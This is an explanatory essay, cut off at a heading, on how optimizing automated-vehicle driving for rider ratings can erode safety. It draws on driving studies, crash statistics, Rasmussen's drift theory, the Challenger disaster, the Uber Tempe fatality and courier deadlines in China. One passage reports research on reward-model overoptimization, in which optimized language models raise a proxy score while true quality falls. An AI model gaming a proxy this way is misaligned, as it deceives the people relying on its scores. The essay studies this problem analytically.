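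Drivers who prefer a short gap also don't seem to be better at handling one. In simulator experiments by the U.S. Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), drivers using a cooperative system had to handle an emergency themselves. Those who followed more closely tended to step in faster, but a driver's preferred gap had no significant effect on whether they avoided a collision. FHWA concluded that performance depended more on the gap the system was set to than on the driver's preference.

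Many drivers are content with a longer gap when a car provides one. U.S. DOT's *Field Study on Adaptive Cruise Control* (2023) describes a test in which 24 people drove around Washington, D.C., at nine speeds from 25 to 65 mph. Nearly 80 percent were consistently comfortable with the gap a production cruise control kept. The share was lowest at 45 mph, where it was 56 percent. Drivers may not miss a button for shortening the gap, even if they would use one.

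### Smoothness, speed and hesitation

People who rate a whole driving style may like one part of it and only tolerate another. They most consistently like smooth braking. In *Balancing comfort and efficiency*, Carlowitz, Madigan and Goodridge (2026) drove 41 people around a test track in a real automated car that braked at 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5 m/s². The passengers generally preferred the two gentler rates, but accepted the hardest when a pedestrian came into view unexpectedly.

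Gentle braking has to start earlier. From 50 km/h, a car stops in 28 meters at 3.5 m/s² but needs 64 meters at 1.5 m/s². To give passengers the gentle braking they want, a car therefore has to detect a pedestrian sooner and start slowing farther away, which also gives the pedestrian and any driver behind more time. But a car that slowed less often for objects it was unsure about would feel just as smooth on most trips without providing that benefit.

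A short gap can also make the ride less smooth. Several of the first drivers in the California test complained that the cooperative system kept speeding up and backing off at the 0.6-second gap, and one preferred longer gaps only because they felt smoother. Halfway through the experiment, Nowakowski and colleagues made the system less aggressive in holding its gap. The change had no significant effect on the gaps people chose, but with only eight drivers in each group, the test could easily have missed one. Removing a discomfort could still make people more willing to follow closely.

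Comfort and familiarity are also different. In *Drivers' Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles* (Peng, Merat and colleagues, 2022), 24 people rode in a moving simulator with a defensive style and an aggressive style, both recorded from human drivers, and a third produced by machine learning. They found the defensive style the most comfortable, especially on more demanding stretches of road. Riders who scored high on a thrill-seeking questionnaire rated the aggressive style as more natural, defined in the study as closest to their own driving. A company that asks whether the car "drives naturally" may therefore get a riskier answer than one that asks about comfort.

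People who only had to imagine the ride wanted an automated car to drive slightly slower than they would. In *Should my automated car drive as I do?*, Delmas, Camps and Lemercier (2023) gave 103 people written scenarios and asked how fast they would drive and how fast they would want an automated car to go. On a highway in clear weather, they wanted the car to do 125 km/h and would have driven at 128 themselves. In heavy rain the figures fell to 104 and 107, so they wanted the car to slow down for rain about as much as they would.

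Actual use of cruise control suggests the opposite, since the Boston drivers in the IIHS study broke the speed limit more often with it on. The two results are not directly comparable, because those drivers remained responsible for the car. But people can ask for a lower speed in a questionnaire without having to accept a longer trip. Older people may also want an automated car to drive faster than they do. Peng and colleagues cite a study in which drivers aged 65 to 84 preferred the faster style of younger drivers to a replay of their own driving.

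People disagree more about when an automated car should hesitate than about how smoothly it should drive. On the German motorway, the riders who did not choose the car's style were especially unhappy with its choice of lane. Some wanted it to move left and go faster, while others wanted it to move right, as the rules require. *Driving Style*, a study comparing human-like and machine-like automated driving, records one rider's complaint that the car went straight through a junction where a person would have stopped to check, even though the rider knew nothing was coming. The trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International reported that riders in the same trial preferred the machine-like style's smoother changes of speed, but that their reactions varied most at junctions.

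Preferences measured in one setting may not hold in another. *Context-Dependent Assessment of Driving Dynamics and User Perception in Automated Driving* (Panzer, Strenge and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 people's rides through roundabouts in public traffic with 20 people's rides through intersections on a test track. Riders rated similar accelerations and steering movements differently in the two settings. Some of this may come from comparing a public road with a test track, but a single average "comfort score" for a car could still hide the difference.

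### From the first ride to the hundredth

The caution people ask for may partly reflect unfamiliarity. Delmas and colleagues also asked participants how much they trusted automated cars, from 1 to 5, and fitted a line to the answers:

preferred car speed - own speed = -9.83 + 2.01 × trust (in km/h)

Someone at the lowest level of trust would want the car to go 7.8 km/h slower than they drive. At the highest level, the difference is only 0.2 km/h. This contradicted the researchers' expectation that the most trusting people would want the car to go faster than they drive. Trust explained only about 15 percent of the variation in these preferences.

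*Do Passengers Want Self-driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* (Galoustian, 2021) reports a similar result from a survey of 352 people by Florida Atlantic University researchers. Those who trusted AI and self-driving cars wanted a car that matched their own level of aggressiveness.

Both studies compared different people at one point in time, so they don't show that anyone's preference changes as their trust grows. If preferences do change this way, a car that kept adjusting to its users would gradually lose the extra caution they wanted at first. Its driving would probably settle near their own style, which is more aggressive than many of them realize.

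Trust seems to increase with experience. In the motorway study, it rose from 3.47 to 3.64 after a single ride, whether or not the car drove like the participant. One driver in the California test used the 2.2-second gap for her first eight commutes with ordinary cruise control, then gradually shortened it to 1.1 seconds over the last four. Most drivers, however, settled on a gap within two commutes, and one never came to like short gaps. Two weeks is too short to show what people want after a hundred rides, and Shah and colleagues leave changes in preference over time to future work.

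Time pressure may also matter, since hurried drivers accept shorter gaps. In the California test, chosen gaps did not differ significantly between morning and evening commutes, but this is weak evidence about time pressure because many morning commuters are not in a hurry. Parents might want a gentler ride with a child in the back. None of these experiments varied who else was in the car, so they don't show how large that effect would be.

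The table compares what people liked or chose with the likely effect on safety.

| Driving feature | What people liked or chose | Likely effect on safety | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle braking | Preferred 1.5 to 2.5 m/s² | Helps if the car starts braking earlier | Mostly |
| Hard braking for a sudden hazard | Accepted it for an unexpected pedestrian | Shortens the stopping distance | Yes |
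| Slowing down in rain | Wanted about 22 km/h less on highways | Leaves more room to stop | Yes |
| Speed in clear weather | Asked for slightly less than their own, but sped more often with cruise control | Higher speed makes crashes likelier and worse | In answers, but not in use |
| Gap with ordinary cruise control | Longer than their own in a simulator, about the same on commutes | A longer gap allows more time to react | Partly |
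| Gap with cooperative cruise control | 0.71 seconds on average | Leaves little time if the system fails | No |
| Stopping to check at junctions | Reactions varied widely | Depends on what the car can detect | Evidence missing |
| Waiting for pedestrians and cyclists when it delays the rider | Not measured in these experiments | Protects third parties | Evidence missing |
| Any of these after months of use | Not measured in these experiments | Depends on how preferences change | Evidence missing |

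## Why can user ratings miss a rise in risk?

Ratings can make an automated car more cautious, since many people want it to drive more gently than they do. But riders may also like something that adds a little risk. A company can learn within days that riders like it, while the added risk may take years to appear in the company's crash records.

In a hypothetical example, a robotaxi company tries a new driving style that turns and merges into smaller gaps in traffic. The new style saves about a minute a trip, and 55 percent of riders prefer it to the old one. It also raises crashes from one to two per million trips.

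### Ten thousand comparisons and no crashes

Suppose 10,000 riders take one trip in each style and pick the one they like better, and 5,500 pick the new style. If riders had no preference, about 5,000 would pick it, with a standard error of 50 (the square root of 10,000 × 0.5 × 0.5). The result is ten standard errors above that, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

The same trips provide almost no information about crash risk. On average, 10,000 trips in the new style produce 0.02 crashes and 10,000 in the old style produce 0.01, so there is a 97 percent chance that none of the 20,000 trips will end in a crash. For either style, 10,000 trips without a crash would only rule out rates above about 300 per million trips (at 95 percent confidence), which is 150 times the new style's true rate.

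To detect the doubling, the company needs enough trips for the difference to stand out from chance. The usual approximation for the number of trips in each style is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (r1 + r2) / (r2 - r1)²

Here r1 and r2 are the crash rates per trip. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. The sum of the rates appears because the variance of a count of rare, independent events equals its average. With one and two crashes per million trips:

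n = 7.85 × 0.000003 / 0.000001² = about 23.5 million

The company would then expect about 24 crashes in the old style and 47 in the new. At 500,000 rides a week, split evenly between the two styles, the test would take 94 weeks and cause about 24 extra crashes. It would need 47 million trips, while a test of riders' preference with the same error rates would need only about 780 comparisons, or 1,560 trips. A larger fleet would shorten both tests, but the crash test would still need about 30,000 times as many trips.

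Even if every rider who crashed chose the old style, support for the new one would fall only from 55 percent to about 54.9999 percent. Each rider's vote counts equally, so one who breaks a leg has no more effect on the result than one who found the old style a little slow.

### What riders learn from safe trips

A rider who takes two trips a day in the new style would need about 475 years to reach a 50% chance of being in a crash. Riders therefore can't learn from their own trips how the two styles differ in risk, and they may conclude that both are safe.

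In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave 100 students choices between gambles. Half read the odds. The others had only their own experience to go on: they clicked on two buttons to sample the payouts, as often as they liked, before choosing one to play for money. In one problem, the options were a certain loss of 3 points and a 10 percent chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of those who read the odds, 36 percent took the gamble, compared with 72 percent of those who sampled.

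The main reason seems to be that people stop sampling too soon. The median student clicked 15 times per problem, and 78 percent of the time the rare outcome came up less often than its odds implied. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, confirmed with more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people that small samples were the largest cause of the difference between the two kinds of choice. Some difference remained even when people had seen the rare outcome about as often as its odds implied, so they also seem to give it too little weight.

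The gambles were for small sums, and the rare outcomes in the 2004 experiment had probabilities of 2.5 to 20 percent, so they are only a rough guide to risks of one in a million. But the sampling problem is far worse for robotaxi riders, because almost all of them will have seen no crashes. Ratings could therefore miss the risk even if riders weighed their own experience perfectly.

Riders also hear about crashes from other people and the news, which can have the opposite effect because people who read about a rare risk tend to give it too much weight. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) notes that experiencing harm can also make people more careful, at least for a while. It cites a study in which young drivers made fewer rapid starts, hard stops and sharp turns for at least two months after a severe collision, then partly returned to their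 old habits in the third month. Riders might therefore rate the new style highly for years and then much lower after one publicized crash, even though the risk per trip had not changed.

Hertwig and Wulff also report that warnings have less influence on people who have already had safe experiences. If so, a company that wants riders to consider the risk should warn them before their first trip in the new style.

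### A mistake or a fair trade?

A rider who knew both the added risk and the time saved could reasonably choose the new style every time. Suppose a crash costs the rider $50,000 on average. An added one-in-a-million chance of a crash then costs $0.05 a trip, while the minute saved is worth $0.33 if the rider values time at $20 an hour.

This depends heavily on how bad the crashes are. Economists price small risks of death using the value of a statistical life. If people would each pay $6 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of dying, that value is $6 million. Van Benthem (2015), in *What is the optimal speed limit on freeways?*, places $6 million within the conventional range. At that value, the new style would leave the rider worse off overall if more than about one in 20 of the extra crashes killed them.

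Riders can also overestimate the benefit. If a rider's time is worth $20 an hour, the new style has to save at least nine seconds to be worth $0.05. *The private (unnoticed) welfare cost of highway speeding behavior from time saving misperceptions* describes a "time saving bias", in which drivers overestimate the time they gain by speeding and so drive faster than is good for them. On a 10-mile highway trip, driving at 70 mph instead of 65 saves about 40 seconds. A robotaxi rider may find the saving even harder to judge, because a brisk ride can feel quicker without being much shorter.

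A high rating could come from a rider who has weighed the risk or from one who has never thought about it. The company could tell riders the crash rate for each style and ask again. If most still chose the new style, that would be good evidence of an informed choice. If they switched, the result would be harder to interpret, because people tend to overweight risks they read about. Some might be rejecting the new style even though its benefits to them outweighed the added risk.

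### People who never rate the ride

Even a well-informed rider has little reason to consider the harm a crash would do to other people. *The Optimal Speed Limit* (Jondrow, Bowes and Levy, 1983) explains the problem for drivers. A driver speeds up until the time gained by going slightly faster is worth no more than the extra fuel and accident risk. When other people bear part of the harm, the best speed for the driver is higher than the best speed for society.

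In the robotaxi example, suppose each extra crash also costs pedestrians, cyclists and people in other cars a total of $500,000. The new style then costs them $0.50 per trip. The rider gains $0.28 per trip, but society as a whole loses $0.22. The ratings would be the same whether the cost to others were zero or ten times as high.

Van Benthem measured a case of this on highways in California, Oregon and Washington, where speed limits rose in 1987 and 1996. Raising a limit by 10 mph made people drive only 3 to 4 mph faster, but fatal accidents rose by 34 to 60 percent compared with similar roads. The costs to society were two to seven times the benefits, yet many drivers gained from going faster. Some of the cost to others came from air pollution, so the gap between drivers' interests and society's would be smaller if only crashes were counted.

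People may want to protect third parties and still choose products that don't. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan ran six online surveys of Americans about whom an autonomous car should harm when a crash is unavoidable. In one, 76 percent of respondents thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, people rated from 1 to 100 how likely they were to buy each kind of car, imagining themselves riding with a relative. The median was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that minimized casualties.

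Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because each person is better off with a car that protects its own passengers but prefers that others have cars that minimize casualties. A law could require all cars to minimize casualties, but most respondents opposed one. The median likelihood of buying a car was 21 if the government required it to minimize casualties and 59 if it did not. Such a law might therefore cause more deaths than it prevented if it delayed the adoption of safer cars.

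The 2015 surveys asked about hypothetical purchases, and the respondents had probably never ridden in an automated car. The scenarios also involved certain death, whereas the robotaxi's new style adds a tiny risk to each of millions of trips. Still, the surveys suggest that the wording of the question matters. "How was your ride?" is closer to the question about buying a car than to the one about morality. A company might get more cautious answers from the same riders if it asked how all robotaxis should behave around pedestrians.

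### Pushing a score too far

Optimizing a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what someone wants, often works at first and then does harm. This is a form of Goodhart's law, the adage that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect in language models. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of people to compare pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, then optimized language models for the proxy score and checked the results against the gold score. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

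One of their methods generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For this method, they found:

gold score = d × (α - β × d)

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's original behavior. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard statistical measure. The constant α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly it erodes. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, d = α/β. With reinforcement learning, the score also rose and fell, but followed a slightly different formula.

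Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall by themselves. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance, the gold score rises half as fast as the proxy but never falls. The proxies must have had some other flaw, such as errors that grew as the answers became more unusual.

Systems without a separate reward model can have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on comparisons, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score.

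More comparisons help, but with sharply diminishing returns. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proved in a simplified model that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Their experiments fitted this closely from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase that raises the square root of the logarithm by only 40 percent. They recommend letting a model move further from its original behavior as the number of comparisons grows, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number.

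In these experiments, the judge's labels were right by definition or contained only random noise, and the proxy was an imperfect copy of the judge. In the robotaxi example, the ratings themselves leave out the crash risk, so even a perfect model of the riders' preferences would leave it out, however many comparisons it learned from. The rule Aouad and colleagues recommend would let the car's driving move further from the original as ratings accumulated, even though the company learned nothing more about crashes.

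Leaving out a cost can still produce the same rise and fall. Suppose the company keeps moving the driving style in the same direction, either in one round of training or over many releases. Each step saves another minute and doubles the crash rate. The table counts only the rider's own costs, at the same prices as before.

| Steps taken | Crashes per million trips | Time saved, per trip | Added crash cost, per trip | Net gain to rider |
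|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | $0.33 | $0.05 | $0.28 |
| 2 | 4 | $0.67 | $0.15 | $0.52 |
| 3 | 8 | $1.00 | $0.35 | $0.65 |
| 4 | 16 | $1.33 | $0.75 | $0.58 |
| 5 | 32 | $1.67 | $1.55 | $0.12 |
| 6 | 64 | $2.00 | $3.15 | -$1.15 |

Riders who notice only the time saved would like every step equally. But their true gain peaks at the third step, and by the sixth they are worse off than when they started. If harm to other people is included, even the first step is a net loss.

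Both the doubling and the constant saving of a minute are assumptions. If riders found the later steps uncomfortable, their ratings would stop the process earlier.

### When ratings would catch the risk

The argument fails if raters can see the risk. The company could show riders how close the car came to hitting anything, or have trained reviewers compare trip recordings that show this information. Riders might still accept the extra $0.05 of risk, but they would do so knowingly. Whether they would also give the car a lower rating for endangering a cyclist depends on how much they care about other people, and Bonnefon's surveys suggest that they care more when asked what is right.

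Penalties for near misses could also fix the problem. If near misses are 1,000 times as common as crashes and double when crashes do, the company would need only 23,500 trips in each style to detect the change, instead of 23.5 million. Subtracting $50 from a trip's score for each near miss would match the rider's expected crash cost, and subtracting $550 instead would also cover other people's losses. But the penalty works only if near misses rise and fall with crashes, and a car could learn to avoid whatever the company counts as a near miss without becoming safer.

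Finally, riders may already prefer the safer style, as the students in Basu's simulator tended to. Ten thousand comparisons would show that preference just as clearly, and the company would keep the lower crash rate without having to measure it.

Real ratings reflect some of this caution. In *Service Quality in the Gig Economy*, Athey, Castillo and Chandar (2019) compared ratings from more than two million Uber trips in Chicago with data from the drivers' phones. After controlling for driver, route and time of the week, they found that riders gave lower ratings when drivers braked hard, accelerated hard or handled their phones. Such ratings slightly penalize risky driving. In an early draft, they also found that Uber drivers drove better than taxi drivers by these measures, although the abstract of the published version, *Service Quality on Online Platforms*, describes their behavior as "comparable".

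But riders disliked delay more than hard braking. A trip's average rating fell by 0.004 stars when hard braking rose by one standard deviation, and by 0.023 stars when the trip took one standard deviation longer than expected. In the morning rush, riders no longer marked drivers down for high speeds, and Uber drivers lost most of their advantage over taxi drivers in avoiding hard braking. Athey and colleagues measured driving rather than crashes, so their results don't show whether the ratings made trips safer overall.

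## How do small changes add up to a large loss of safety?

A company that counted near misses would soon notice a change that doubled its crash rate. Smaller changes are harder to notice, so a car can pass a reasonable safety check at every release and still end up much riskier.

### What ten passed checks allow

Suppose a robotaxi company approves a new version of its software if it is at most 2 percent riskier than the version before. Some allowance of this kind is unavoidable, because no test can show that two versions are exactly equally safe. If every release uses the full allowance, the risk after n releases is:

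risk = starting risk × 1.02^n

After ten releases the car is 22 percent riskier than it was at the start, even though it passed every check. After 35 releases the risk has doubled. A company that released a version every two weeks would reach 35 releases in about 16 months.

The 22 percent is the most that the checks permit, and the actual change could be much smaller. If each release moved the risk up or down at random by as much as 2 percent, ten releases would typically leave it within about 4 percent of where it began. The increase gets close to 22 percent only if nearly every release raises the risk by almost 2 percent. Preference tuning could cause such steady increases if riders like a brisker ride.

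The company can't detect the individual steps from crash counts. At one crash per million trips, detecting a 2 percent rise would take about 40 billion trips in each version, according to the formula used earlier for the robotaxi test. The company therefore has to rely on simulations, near misses and engineers' judgment. It would see the whole 22 percent rise only if it compared the tenth release with a fixed earlier version instead of with the ninth.

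### Rasmussen's boundary

A theory of industrial accidents explains why the push might be steady. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) drew on decades of research at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark to describe people at work as moving within a space that has three boundaries. The company fails financially if they cross the first, the workload becomes unacceptable if they cross the second, and someone may have an accident if they cross the third.

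Managers push for lower costs, and workers look for easier ways to do the job. Both pressures move work away from the first two boundaries and toward an accident. People also keep trying small variations, which Rasmussen compared to the random motion of gas molecules. They get quick feedback on cost and effort, but often none on how close they are to an accident until they have crossed the safety boundary.

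Layered defenses can make it harder to see how close a system is to the boundary of safe operation. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian only if its software, a separate emergency brake and a human supervisor all fail, and each fails independently once in 100 encounters. All three fail together once in a million encounters. If the company switches off the emergency brake, collisions happen once in 10,000 encounters, a hundred times as often. But the other 9,999 still end safely, so they give nobody a sign of the added risk. Rasmussen concluded that layered defenses tend to decay when pressure to cut costs dominates.

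Rasmussen's main example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. He traced the accident to choices about the ship's stability, loading, passenger numbers, schedules and docking. People in different departments made these choices at different times to save money or time, and none of them could see the combined effect.

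The theory predicts that margins will shrink where the pressure for efficiency is strong and nobody measures the distance to the boundary. It also predicts that people will use up an added margin, and Rasmussen cited the Munich taxi drivers with anti-lock brakes as evidence. He preferred to show people where the boundary is and let them practice near it. He thought working close to a known boundary might be safer than demanding a large margin that erodes unpredictably.

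Rasmussen wrote about cost and effort, but a customer preference for speed would act in much the same way. A preference for caution would act like the safety campaigns in his model, which counter the pressure to save money but work only as long as someone keeps them going.

Rasmussen built the theory largely from disasters, which is its weakness. Investigators can nearly always find a series of cost-saving decisions before an accident, but nobody investigates companies that made similar decisions without one. His paper cites research on US aircraft carriers, whose crews kept a great deal of redundancy even at high tempo. Airlines also became much safer over several decades of fierce price competition. A fair test would measure safety margins at many companies for years, before any of them had an accident, and check whether the margins shrank fastest where the pressure was greatest.

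### When a warning becomes normal

Rasmussen's workers can't see the boundary, but the engineers whom the sociologist Diane Vaughan described in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) saw the warning signs and gradually stopped treating them as warnings. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986 after a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets let hot gas escape, killing all seven people aboard. Engineers had first found heat damage to a seal in 1981, after the second shuttle flight. The design did not allow for any, but they studied the damage, concluded that plenty of margin remained and accepted it. When the damage came back on later flights, they treated the earlier decision as a precedent.

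Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. In her account, the managers and engineers followed NASA's procedures each time they accepted a risk, so they were not knowingly breaking the rules. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, compared the reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving one shot is little evidence that the next will be safe.

If Vaughan is right, records from before an accident should show people accepting the same warning repeatedly, on looser and looser terms. A deliberate gamble is the better explanation if the records show that people thought the danger unacceptable and went ahead anyway. There is some evidence of both in the *Challenger* case. The night before the launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer advised against flying in the cold, and their managers overruled them. Vaughan argued that even this decision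 followed the usual rules, but it also fits a choice to put the schedule first.

A single disaster also can't show how often accepted warnings lead to harm. Every large engineering program accepts some unexpected results, and most are probably harmless.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The most reliable account is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car, a modified Volvo SUV, was driving itself at close to the 45 mph speed limit. One Uber employee, the operator, supervised from the driver's seat.

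The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, at a distance of about 350 feet (107 meters). The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Radar detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
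| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | The classification alternated between "other" and "vehicle", with no predicted path into the car's lane |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | The software classified her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | It classified her as an unknown object partly in the lane and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | It predicted a collision that it could no longer steer around, and a one-second delay began |
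| 0.2 | 41 mph | The delay ended, an alert sounded and the software planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | The operator took the wheel |

Uber called the delay "action suppression". It applied when avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. For one second, the software held back the braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second but received no alert. Afterwards, the car would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that would prevent the collision, not if it would just make the impact less severe. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber said it had added the delay because false alarms could make the car perform extreme maneuvers unnecessarily.

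Without the delay, the car would have hit Herzberg at 31 to 35 mph instead of 39, as roughly estimated from the recorded speeds. Braking at 7 m/s² from the moment the car predicted the collision would have reduced the impact speed to about 18 mph, but the limit on how fast braking could build up made that impossible. The larger failure came in the four seconds before the delay, when the software was tracking Herzberg without predicting her path.

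The Volvo's own emergency braking could have helped, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo told NTSB that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and that the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. In a later investigation, NTSB recommended that Ford require automatic emergency braking to be on whenever its BlueCruise driver assistance is in use.

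That left the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent about a third of the time the car was moving looking down, including five of the last six seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. Until the fall of 2017, Uber had put two people in each car. After a new tablet made it easier to log events, Uber gave one person both jobs, which let it run more cars.

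A human supervisor is also a weaker safeguard than the calculation with three independent layers assumes. The more reliable a machine seems, the less closely people monitor it, and Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The company filmed its operators but rarely checked the recordings.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It said the contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, Arizona's weak supervision of testing, and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

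### How much did a smooth ride matter?

The case that passenger comfort played a part comes from the press, not from the NTSB's report, whose probable cause and findings don't mention it. Business Insider interviewed seven current and former employees in 2018 and saw internal documents. It reported that in November 2017 a product manager asked engineers to develop "rider-experience metrics" and set a limit of one "bad experience" per ride for a year-end demonstration. Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake hard or swerve in an emergency. They restored some of the swerving a few weeks later, but not the hard braking.

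In *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term*, Matousek and Bort attributed the decision partly to a wish to impress Uber's new chief executive, who was due to take a demonstration ride around April. But in their email, the engineers justified it on safety grounds, writing that a sudden maneuver could itself cause a crash if the operator and other drivers were not paying attention. One employee pointed out that gentler responses might also make the ride smoother, but that describes an effect and doesn't establish the motive.

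The engineers' reason was plausible. The NTSB counted 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode over the previous year and a half, and in 25 of them another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. The NTSB did not say how many of those 25 followed unnecessary braking. Business Insider also reported that one car's hard braking made a test driver so ill that he could not stand up. After riding in the car himself, a safety manager took drivers off the route until engineers fixed the problem, a repair needed for both comfort and safety.

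The timing of the two emails suggests that ride quality played some part, but not how large a part. The emails may also describe different software from the version in the car that hit Herzberg, since the engineers wrote of suppressing emergency maneuvers, while the NTSB found a one-second delay followed by limited braking. Uber had also stopped carrying passengers in its test cars in November 2017, so it was not using rider ratings to tune the car at the time, and its managers were at most trying to please one important passenger who had not yet taken the ride.

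The NTSB's timeline shows that the software kept tracking Herzberg but misjudged what she was and where she was going. An earlier blog post, *Uber reported to have made an error tuning perception system*, gave a different explanation. It quoted the news site The Information as saying that Uber executives believed the software had been set to ignore too many harmless objects, such as plastic bags.

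Rasmussen's theory fits the crash fairly well. Uber gave a different reason for each safeguard it weakened: radar interference for the Volvo brakes, false alarms for the delay, and a larger fleet for the single operator. It had no safety division and no manager whose only job was to assess the risk of testing on public roads. One engineer told Business Insider that teams did not always know when another team had disabled a feature.

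Vaughan's account fits less well, because people were still raising alarms. Days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck operation, warned in a leaked email that the cars were "routinely in accidents" and that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February (Fortune, 2018). That rate is far higher than NTSB's count of 37 implies, perhaps because Miller included minor damage and cars that people were driving manually. Uber also made at least two of the changes by explicit decision within about six months, so if this was drift, only the combined loss of safety was unplanned.

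After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and removed the delay. It also moved its radars to another frequency so that the Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. Uber told the NTSB that false alarms had not caused more hard braking since then, although by that time it was testing newer software at no more than 25 mph.

### Faster couriers, shorter deadlines

Customers' preferences played a clearer role in Chinese food delivery, where platforms competed on speed. *Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System*, an investigation of the two largest platforms, Meituan and Ele.me, published in the magazine *Renwu* in September 2020, reported that the longest time allowed for a 3-kilometer delivery fell from 60 minutes in 2016 to 45 in 2017 and 38 in 2018. Nine successive cuts of 5 percent would have reduced the time by about the same amount.

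Couriers who arrived late could lose pay, and many told the magazine that they ran red lights or rode against traffic to avoid it. The platforms' software estimated delivery times from past deliveries, so faster riding made shorter deadlines look achievable, and the shorter deadlines gave couriers a reason to ride faster still. Their speed showed what they would do to avoid a penalty, so it was not a preference signal. Customers got their meals sooner, while couriers and pedestrians took on the added risk.

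The evidence for shorter deadlines and dangerous riding comes from documents and interviews, but the feedback loop is partly an inference, because outsiders could not inspect the software. Better routing could also have shortened delivery times without anyone riding faster. Even at 15 km/h, 3 kilometers takes only 12 minutes, so the deadline probably caused trouble mainly when a restaurant was slow or a courier had several orders.

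The evidence on injuries is weaker. Shanghai police figures cited by *Renwu* showed one courier killed or injured every two and a half days in the first half of 2017. Orders were growing quickly, so such counts don't show whether each delivery became more dangerous.

Ele.me responded to the article by adding a button that let customers give the courier five or ten extra minutes. Customers could now express a preference for caution, though critics objected that the button shifted the platform's responsibility onto customers. Meituan said it would give couriers eight minutes of leeway.

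In July 2021, China's market regulator and six other government bodies told platforms to base performance targets on more typical results, not the "strictest algorithm", and to relax delivery deadlines. In September, Meituan said it calculated four estimates of the delivery time and gave couriers the longest. That protects a courier when one estimate is unreasonably short. But if all four estimates depend on recent deliveries, they could all still shrink as couriers speed up.

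## What happens when a driving model is trained on preferences?

Developers usually train a driving model first to imitate recorded human driving, so it can pick up bad habits, much as delivery platforms estimated their deadlines partly from couriers who were already speeding. Some researchers then train the model to favor some maneuvers over others. In published tests, this second stage has mostly made simulated cars safer. But the preferences in those tests came mainly from safety rules, so the results don't show what would happen if passengers' preferences were used instead.

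### Preferred and rejected trajectories

A driving model uses camera images and other sensor data to produce a trajectory, which is the car's planned position at each moment over the next few seconds. Preference tuning starts with a model that already imitates human drivers. Developers freeze one copy as a reference and keep training another. For each recorded traffic scene, the model generates many trajectories, and a person, a rule or another AI model marks one as preferred and one as rejected.

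Direct preference optimization then makes the preferred trajectory more likely and the rejected one less likely by minimizing a loss:

loss = -log σ(β × [log(π(w) / πref(w)) - log(π(l) / πref(l))])

The preferred trajectory is w and the rejected one is l. The model in training gives w the probability π(w), and the frozen copy gives it πref(w). The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(-x)) is the one in the Bradley-Terry formula. The constant β controls how far the model tends to move from the frozen copy.

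At the start, the two copies are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the preferred trajectory and halves that of the rejected one. With β = 1, the loss falls to 0.22, and further training can reduce it only a little more. With β = 0.1, it falls only to 0.63, so training keeps pushing the two probabilities apart.

The formula has no term for safety, so whether tuning widens or narrows the safety margin depends on how the pairs are chosen.

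### Rejecting paths that look human but are risky

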